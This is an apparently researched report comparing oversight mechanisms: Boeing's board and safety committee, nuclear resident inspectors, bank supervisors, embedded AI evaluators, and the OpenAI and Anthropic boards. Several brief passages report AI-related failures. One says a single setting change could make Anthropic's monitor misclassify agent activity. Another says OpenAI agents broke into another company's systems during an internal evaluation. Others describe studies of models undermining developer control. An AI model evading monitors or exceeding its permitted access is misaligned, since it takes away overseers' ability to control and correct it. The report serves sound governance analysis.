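On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. On November 7, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order telling pilots how to respond if a false sensor reading caused the plane's nose to pitch down.

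According to the shareholders, the directors learned about the crash mainly from the press and from Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive. Muilenburg first wrote to them about a week after the crash and assured them that the 737 MAX was safe. In mid-November the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the new software from airlines and pilots. Muilenburg told the directors that the report was untrue.

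The board held its first conference call about the crash 25 days after it happened, on November 23, and attendance was optional. The directors discussed the crash again at their regular December meeting but did not start their own investigation. In February 2019 they decided to delay any internal investigation until the official ones were over, or until they judged it appropriate.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again responded to a false reading. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

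In November 2018, the board could have hired independent engineers to assess whether the plane was safe to fly while the official investigation continued. Instead, it relied on an executive who had strong reasons to believe that it was. The directors' best defense is that the FAA, which had far more technical expertise than they did, had let the plane keep flying. Waiting for the official investigators also avoided duplicating their work, but the engineers would have had a narrower question to answer, and Indonesia did not publish its final report on Lion Air until October 2019, more than seven months after the second crash.

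### The duty to monitor

Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty to monitor their company. It is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million because of improper payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure an adequate reporting system exists. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes Allen as saying that a claim that directors failed to do this is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

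Directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then deliberately ignoring its warnings. The second kind of breach requires a "red flag", a warning so clear that doing nothing implies bad faith.

In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court made it clearer what a board has to set up. The case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, followed a listeria outbreak caused by Blue Bell's ice cream in which three people died. A lower court had dismissed a shareholder's suit, reasoning that the real complaint was about how well the company's controls had worked, not whether they existed. The Supreme Court reversed. Blue Bell's managers had food safety procedures, but the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) quotes the court's minimum requirement that directors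 "make a good faith effort — i.e., try" to set up such a system. They have wide discretion over how to do it.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing, treating airplane safety as central to the company, as food safety was to Blue Bell. It found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, namely that the board had no system for monitoring safety before the Lion Air crash and that it then ignored the crash as a red flag. The court let the claim against the directors proceed but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

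The court also took the directors' public statements as support for the inference that they knew their oversight had fallen short. David Calhoun, then the lead independent director, told reporters in 2019 that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the plane, but on the facts alleged, neither statement was true.

### Why shareholders seldom win

A lawsuit over harm to a company normally belongs to the company, so its board decides whether to sue. Shareholders can bypass the board only by showing that too many of its members could not judge the matter impartially, for instance because they face a substantial risk of personal liability. To establish that risk under *Caremark*, shareholders have to show that directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they were grossly negligent.

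Shareholders also have to allege specific facts before they can demand evidence through the ordinary legal process, though Delaware law lets them request certain company records first. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) uses the Boeing case to show how much those records matter. Agendas and minutes can show that a board never discussed safety, but they are much less likely to show what directors were thinking during a discussion of it.

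In November 2021 the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million. Their insurers, not the directors, paid the money to Boeing (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*, 2021). The sum was about 1% of the $22.5 billion that the crashes had cost the company, according to Montgomery's *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (2022).

The settlement also required Boeing to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair and to keep at least three directors with relevant safety, engineering or aviation experience. The company agreed to publish yearly safety reports and to run an ombudsperson program for at least five years, according to Carrier Management. Employees who certify airplanes on the FAA's behalf could take their concerns to the ombudsperson.

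### The safety committee at work

Boeing's board had set up a temporary safety committee in April 2019 and the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August. OpenAI's board later adopted its own version of this structure. The settlement added detailed reporting requirements.

*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes the result. Morgan Zurn, the judge in both Boeing cases, was ruling on a second shareholder lawsuit, again at the pleading stage but this time with extensive board papers to consult. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about every six weeks, counting emergency sessions after the 2024 accident. Its members were independent directors with extensive experience in fields such as engineering, aviation and safety. The full board met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety each time.

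The committee received regular reports on safety risks, the company's safety management system and recent incidents. Boeing aimed to tell the committee or the board about a significant incident within 24 hours of learning of it, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

Directors were no longer hearing only good news. Managers told them about an inexperienced workforce, defective parts from suppliers and debris left inside planes. In June 2023 the committee learned that the rate of rework (repairs of earlier defects) had risen since 2022. A yearly compliance report covered "stamping", in which employees certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. Stamping violations had held steady from 2021 through 2023, and the company's countermeasures had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement".

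### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when its door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off at about 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

The plane's fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory with defective rivets. To reach them, workers removed four bolts and opened the door plug. They replaced the rivets but did not put the bolts back. Boeing's procedures reserved this job for particular technicians, none of whom were working when the crew closed the plug, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US air accidents.) Nobody recorded the removal, so no inspector checked the work.

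Reports to the committee could not have included this removal, because they summarized company records and nobody had recorded it. The broader problem was easier to see, since Boeing later acknowledged in a plea agreement with the Justice Department that the FAA had taken numerous formal or informal actions since 2019 over its policy on removing parts. Directors learned from the compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 that Boeing had received FAA letters of investigation and notices of formal action. But Zurn found no specific allegation that they knew what those notices were about. If they didn't, they knew that the FAA had complaints but not that one concerned the practice that would cause the accident. A director could have found this out by asking for copies of the letters.

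Later reviews also found weaknesses below the board. In the two years before the door plug blowout, Boeing's safety management system was inadequate and did not proactively identify risks, according to Airways' *NTSB: Boeing to Blame for Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Jennifer Homendy, who led the NTSB, told its June 2025 meeting that the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported. An expert panel convened by the FAA before the blowout reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees saw Boeing's safety culture very differently. A committee that hears mainly from senior managers would probably get their view of it.

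The board could not depend on the FAA as a second source of information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the FAA audited Boeing's manufacturing more than 50 times a year but had no clear standards for what the audits should cover. The agency also routinely threw away inspection records after five years, which made recurring problems harder to spot. After the blowout, a special FAA audit found 97 alleged violations at Boeing. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that the FAA keep the older records and convene an independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's commercial airplane division.

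The committee made the board respond faster. It met within a day of the blowout and twice more in the following week, and some of its members joined an inspection of the factory on January 18. After the Lion Air crash, the directors had taken more than three weeks to hold an optional call. One accident can't show that the committee was useless, since nobody knows how many others it helped prevent.

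### The second lawsuit

The new suit tested the "repeat offender" theory, under which directors should face stiffer liability if their company fails again after promising reforms (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit*, 2026). In June 2025 the court barred the shareholders from using even documents that the parties to a related federal case had already exchanged, according to Stanisci's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility*.

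Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. Many of the alleged red flags were ordinary business risks, such as hiring difficulties and late parts. The plaintiffs did not allege that others, such as debris in planes, were connected to the blowout. The stamping violations came closer, but managers had reported them along with the steps they were taking, and nothing in the reports called for the board to step in. A tripwire might have helped, such as a rule requiring the committee to order an outside review after two years without improvement.

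The shareholders also argued that the board kept production targets it knew the company could not meet safely. Zurn found that managers had repeatedly delayed planned production increases when problems arose, which made bad faith hard to infer.

The decision does not establish that the committee's oversight was good, because under *Caremark* directors who make a sincere effort are not liable even if the effort is poor. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think the ruling may make *Caremark* claims even harder. The shareholders' complaint included 95 pages on routine reports from about three years. Zurn had a practical reason for caution, since boards would have an incentive to ask for fewer reports if each one could become evidence of disloyalty.

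Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Directors reading the reports had similar trouble telling which risks were red flags, because the FAA's notices appeared among dozens of other risks that managers said they were already handling.

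## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and supervisors at large banks

Boeing's safety committee relied largely on summaries from managers. An overseer can rely less on such summaries by stationing its own staff on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978, and bank regulators have long had teams at the largest banks.

Besides access to the site, residents need the expertise to recognize a serious problem and a way to get their findings to someone who will act on them. Inspectors at an Ohio nuclear plant saw signs of dangerous corrosion without realizing what they meant. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors identified many of the problems but were too slow to force changes before the bank failed.

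### How resident inspection works

In the early 1970s, federal inspectors traveled to nuclear plants from regional offices. They had little time on site, so they had to place "considerable confidence in records" kept by the plants' owners, according to an NRC memo. A trial that began in 1974 stationed two inspectors, each near two sites. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and assigned its first 20 resident inspectors the next year. The aims, according to NRC (1997), were to learn more about conditions at the plants, check owners' performance independently and respond better to incidents.

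In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident sped up the expansion of the NRC's resident inspector program, but at first it also drew staff away. The NRC had wanted 49 inspectors on site by the end of that September but had only 40, partly because it needed people to respond to the accident, according to NRC records. *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites*, a 1979 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, describes a plan to have 174 resident inspectors by the end of fiscal year 1981. Every operating plant had resident inspectors by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

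From 1988 the NRC assigned each site one more resident than it had reactors, so a site with two reactors had three residents. The agency made exceptions for owners with a record of superior performance (NRC, 1999). A senior resident leads the team, and specialists from the regional offices carry out some of the inspections.

Residents usually start the day by checking the control room and the operators' logs. Once they have met the security and radiation safety requirements, federal rules give them the same immediate access to the plant as a regular employee. Plant workers are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming, so residents can make surprise checks. Residents report to supervisors at a regional office of the NRC, and the plant's managers have no authority over them.

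The NRC has worried from the start that residents would lose their objectivity by working alongside the same people every day, so it limits their stay at one site, normally to seven years. More frequent moves would protect independence better but would waste more of what residents learn about a plant. Residents also take refresher training on their plant's reactor technology every three years, according to the NRC. That may be often enough for a reactor design that hardly changes, but an inspector at an AI developer would be out of date long before then.

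### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held in the high-pressure cooling water.

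The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors were working at the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid as a resident inspector saw it during a refueling shutdown in 2000. Boric acid also kept building up on air coolers inside the reactor building, and workers had to change clogged filters on radiation monitors far more often than usual. GAO found that inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognize their importance or fully pass the information on.

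The inspectors had some reason not to be alarmed. In 1993 the nuclear industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that plants would probably detect leaks before the leaks seriously damaged a reactor lid, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. The NRC also regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. In the detection-delay model, having inspectors on site every day cut the interval between looks to a day, but the chance of recognizing the problem at each look stayed close to zero.

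Senior officials then missed a chance to find the hole sooner. In 2001, after inspections had found cracked tubes at similar reactors, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Officials did not yet know about the hole, but they knew the tubes might be cracked. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

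On September 30, 2002, an NRC task force made 51 recommendations to the agency. Senior managers endorsed 49 of them that November, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed FirstEnergy for not giving safety enough attention, and the NRC for assessing the plant without using information it already had. The *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* case study adds that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience elsewhere. Only two similar cases had occurred before, both in 1987.

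The NRC later required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and gave its inspectors more training. But GAO found in 2004 that the NRC had no plans to improve how it spotted early signs of declining safety, decided whether to shut a plant down, or checked that plants had made the changes they promised after an incident. Better training helps an inspector recognize boric acid corrosion, but it doesn't ensure that anyone connects the inspector's observation with clogged filters, cracked tubes at other plants and a pending shutdown decision.

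### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a team to each of the large banks it supervises. The team monitors the bank all year through regular financial data, meetings with managers and examinations of particular risks. When it identifies a weakness, it sends the bank a supervisory finding and expects the bank to fix it. If the bank is too slow, the Federal Reserve can downgrade its rating, negotiate an agreement or issue a formal order.

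Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups and roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank on April 28, seven weeks after the bank collapsed. The review found that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks, and that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable it was becoming as it grew. When supervisors identified weaknesses, they did not do enough to get them fixed quickly. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

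In November 2021, 16 months before the run, supervisors issued findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. They noticed shortcomings in how it managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to downgrade the bank's rating for that risk and spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement on its risk management, but the bank failed before they finished either one.

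Like the Boeing directors with their dozens of reported risks, the bank's managers and supervisors had to work out which of the 31 findings could make the bank fail, and a longer list would not have helped. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, recommended guidance requiring supervisors to look at future risks and relevant financial indicators.

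Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, also blamed a policy shift that had lowered standards and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, an anonymous banking lawyer's first reading of the review on bankregblog, describes conclusions of this kind as the most interesting and also "the most nebulous". Barr had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, and the policy he blamed came mostly from his predecessor. But the long delays are documented, whatever caused them.

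### Deference and capture

A 2009 report had already described how information could get stuck between supervisors at a bank and their superiors. After the financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its supervision of banks. Beim (2014) described the project to a Senate committee.

Beim found that managers at the New York Fed weakened findings by insisting on consensus and several layers of vetting, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2014). Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting someone senior. Several people Beim interviewed thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference". CU Times (2014) reported that some supervisors worked in the banks' offices but lacked the initiative to act on what they saw. Examiners said it was demoralizing when a bank complained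 about them and their managers did not support them.

One supervisor called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. Capture doesn't require bribery. Beim's report noted that examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs and often thought a "non-confrontational style" would help, according to Bloomberg News. People may well tell a friendly examiner more, as in the friendly board model, but that information loses most of its value if the examiner never presses for changes.

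Regulators have tried several remedies. Tenure limits like the NRC's prevent long friendships. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised, which makes it harder for the bank to reward leniency with a job. Bloomberg News reported that a plan to stop banks from winning over the examiners in their offices was dropped during President Trump's first term.

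*Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, criticizes Beim for treating capture as a management problem. It argues that capture results from giving regulators power over an industry, so extending that power will make capture worse. Beim's evidence came from interviews at one institution, so it can't show how common capture is. But some of what he found was a management problem. If superiors routinely weaken findings, moving examiners to a different bank every few years won't help.

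Both programs have come under pressure to intrude less. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor oversight process to reduce "unnecessary burdens". That fall Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr, told Federal Reserve examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. The important findings at Silicon Valley Bank did not stand out. A shorter list could make such findings easier to notice, but a smaller staff may find fewer of them.

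### Outside staff at AI developers

AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors, but researchers have proposed several versions. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants a few people from an outside organization stationed permanently at each company on the government's behalf. They would follow internal chats, examine logs and question executives. Leicht argues that many serious risks come from decisions about how to train a model, long before its release. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Michael Bennett considers working on site less important than continuous monitoring, broad rights to information and deep knowledge of one company.

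*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for ways around the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could cause the company to misclassify an agent's activity and make that activity much less likely to be monitored. Someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would probably have missed this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July 2026 agent incident.

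In September the chief executives of both companies promised evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun to receive it. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but can't veto their conclusions.

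In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training.

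The groups have less access than employees do. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

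Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of groups but argues that it does not fulfill the September promise. The NRC's resident inspectors are in a stronger position because federal rules give them access that the plant's owner can't renegotiate.

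### Secrecy, talent and independence

Developers worry first that outsiders will learn valuable secrets. Evaluators in the building may overhear conversations or see systems that have nothing to do with their work, and they could later join a competitor. The evaluators' security may also be weak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models earlier in the year.

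Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be required to use company devices, stay away from unrelated work, and wait before joining a competitor. They point out that employees can often move directly to a rival, so under a well-designed arrangement, evaluators might leak less than the company's own staff. Working on site can also be safer than sending access credentials over the internet.

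Legal exposure is harder to avoid. A court could force evaluators to hand over their records, as one US court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. As long as the arrangements are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes on a risk that a less careful competitor does not face. That is a good argument for making the arrangements compulsory, which would also protect evaluators from losing access after an unwelcome report.

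Qualified people are also scarce. Most researchers who can evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, according to Tech Policy Press. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. Permanent teams at several developers would need far more people, and the small groups that could supply them would have to pull staff from other safety work. The NRC had similar trouble in 1979, but it could draw on an existing inspection force and a federal budget.

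Independence depends partly on money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, though it used the company's models for free. Before the assessments began, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may still make models safer, but a board or legislature should not count it as an independent check.

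*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own evaluators. It also proposes that evaluators become supervisors with the power to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The paper acknowledges that a power to stop things can go unused. Swiss regulators had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years before it collapsed in 2023, but they never used their strongest powers.

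The safety committee of OpenAI's board can read evaluators' reports without redactions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026). Charnock and colleagues recommend going further and taking serious concerns to a government body if the company fails to resolve them.

Legislators have no such route yet. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business and technology committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on AI research at the company. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in a reply titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White cited the concern behind the redactions, that disclosure could help competitors, but accepted that withholding the text made METR's work hard for others to verify.

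Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day that having a good reason not to publish something did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A parliamentary committee could offer secure offices and trusted staff, as the US intelligence committees did in the 1970s.

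## Safety oversight by the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike outside evaluators, who can only warn an AI developer about a danger, its directors can usually make it stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given control over their boards to bodies that are supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. OpenAI's original arrangement had its first serious test in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, who returned four days later.

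### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors' main duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Three of the six directors worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On November 17, Sutskever and the outside directors removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

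More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The directors had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority to dismiss him, but the company couldn't run without its staff and its investors' money.

Toner gave examples on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

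Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI said Altman had no financial interest in the fund. These are reasonable answers to the first two complaints. The third is the most serious for a board meant to oversee safety, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing what Altman told the directors.

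The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety. They found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

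A board's loss of trust in its chief executive can be a safety problem even when no particular model worries the directors. If they rely on him for their information about safety, they can't oversee it once they stop believing him.

Sutskever testified about his own part in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved. He did not send the memo to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the problem disappear.

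The outside directors had a source of information besides the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it was a file compiled by one of his subordinates, partly from another subordinate's account. If the directors had had their own staff, that staff could have checked the claims before the board acted. The findings might not have changed the directors' minds about Altman, but they would have given the board evidence to show employees who asked why he had been removed.

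### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director, according to a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general.

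Several people and groups share responsibility for deciding whether a model is safe to release:

| Person or group | Role |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI employees) | Assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards |
| Chief executive, or someone he designates | Decides whether the model is safe enough to release |
| Safety and Security Committee (part of the foundation) | Can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release |
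| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and removes the company's directors |

Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee doesn't have to show that managers broke a rule, which would be hard for directors who know less about the model than managers do.

Altman still makes the ordinary decisions. A release can go ahead unless the committee intervenes, so the committee has to learn about any problem in time. If every major release needed the committee's approval, managers would have to show it the evidence first, and a late or incomplete briefing would delay the release. But decisions about safe models would also be slower, and committee members might start approving releases routinely.

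In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. Managers write most of this material, but the committee can also read outside evaluators' reports without redactions.

OpenAI has not disclosed how often the committee meets, whether it has permanent staff, or how long before a release it gets the test results. A committee that meets monthly and employs two engineers could do far more than one that meets quarterly and reads what managers send, but outsiders can't tell which one OpenAI's committee resembles. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

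The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were in place. This is the committee's main power, but Kolter declined to say whether it had ever used it, citing confidentiality.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. But they don't think more stops mean better oversight. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before a stop was necessary. OpenAI could publish that number once a year without revealing anything about its models.

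### Who sits on which board

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Aprill thinks the 2025 settlement protects the nonprofit's mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly giving out grants. But she worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, which should make it easier to oppose a profitable release. The foundation also appointed Paul Christiano as a director in September 2026. Christiano, who is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, once led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended and later founded the research group that METR grew out of.

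An observer can listen to what managers tell the company's directors but can't vote. One vote rarely changes a board's decision, and the foundation can replace the whole board anyway, so the seat's main value is the information it provides. Christiano has a chance to notice a problem that managers mention to the company's board but leave out of the safety committee's papers. If they leave it out of both, Christiano can learn of it only from employees or outside evaluators.

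Halting a release may also come too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. A model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems during an internal evaluation. The committee's power to change safety procedures is probably more useful against such harm than its power over releases, because procedures can cover internal use.

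Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, and who decided. Such records would suit a committee that meets only occasionally, because its members could pick 20 at random and ask to speak to the people who had objected.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

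Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic went public in November 2026, but its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

Public shareholders therefore have little power over either group of directors. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders' control would end if the company that holds their special share had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Stokel-Walker notes that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties. This requirement protects the trust from impatient investors, though it would also make a badly designed rule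 hard to fix.

Anthropic's trust has only indirect power over a particular model, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release itself. If the trustees thought a release was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace up to four of them and rely on the new majority to overrule the chief executive. A model could easily be on sale before the trustees had chosen new directors, so their influence probably depends on picking the right directors long before a dispute.

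Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission, but it also raises doubts about the trustees' independence. He had also seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that the board, rather than managers, make decisions such as whether to release a powerful but risky model.

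Anthropic's founders are better protected from investors than OpenAI's board was in 2023. If the trust and the founders agreed to delay a profitable model, shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't outvote them. A disagreement between the trust and the founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would be a harder case. The trust could change most of the board, but if employees sided with the founders, the new directors could end up in the same position as OpenAI's old ones.

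### Anthropic's reports to its board and trust

The trustees and directors also need to know when to object. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to go ahead with a model that might have reached one of the policy's capability thresholds. Before acting, they had to share their decision with the board and the trust, along with the supporting report and any internal or external feedback.

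Directors and trustees received the evidence while they could still object, but the two executives had already decided, and the policy did not require anyone else's approval. Directors who received a long technical report a few days before a planned release would have had little time to find an expert to check it.

The version that took effect in February 2026 relies more on risk reports, which Anthropic committed to publish every three to six months. These cover the risks from the company's models as a whole, which is useful because a model that is safe to release may still add to risks elsewhere in the company. But a director who relied on the reports alone could be about as out of date as one who attended only quarterly or half-yearly meetings.

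Regular reports work best in combination with a report before each major decision. The regular reports let directors compare the same measurements over time, and the report before a decision gives them the latest evidence about the model in question.

### What twelve companies have promised in writing

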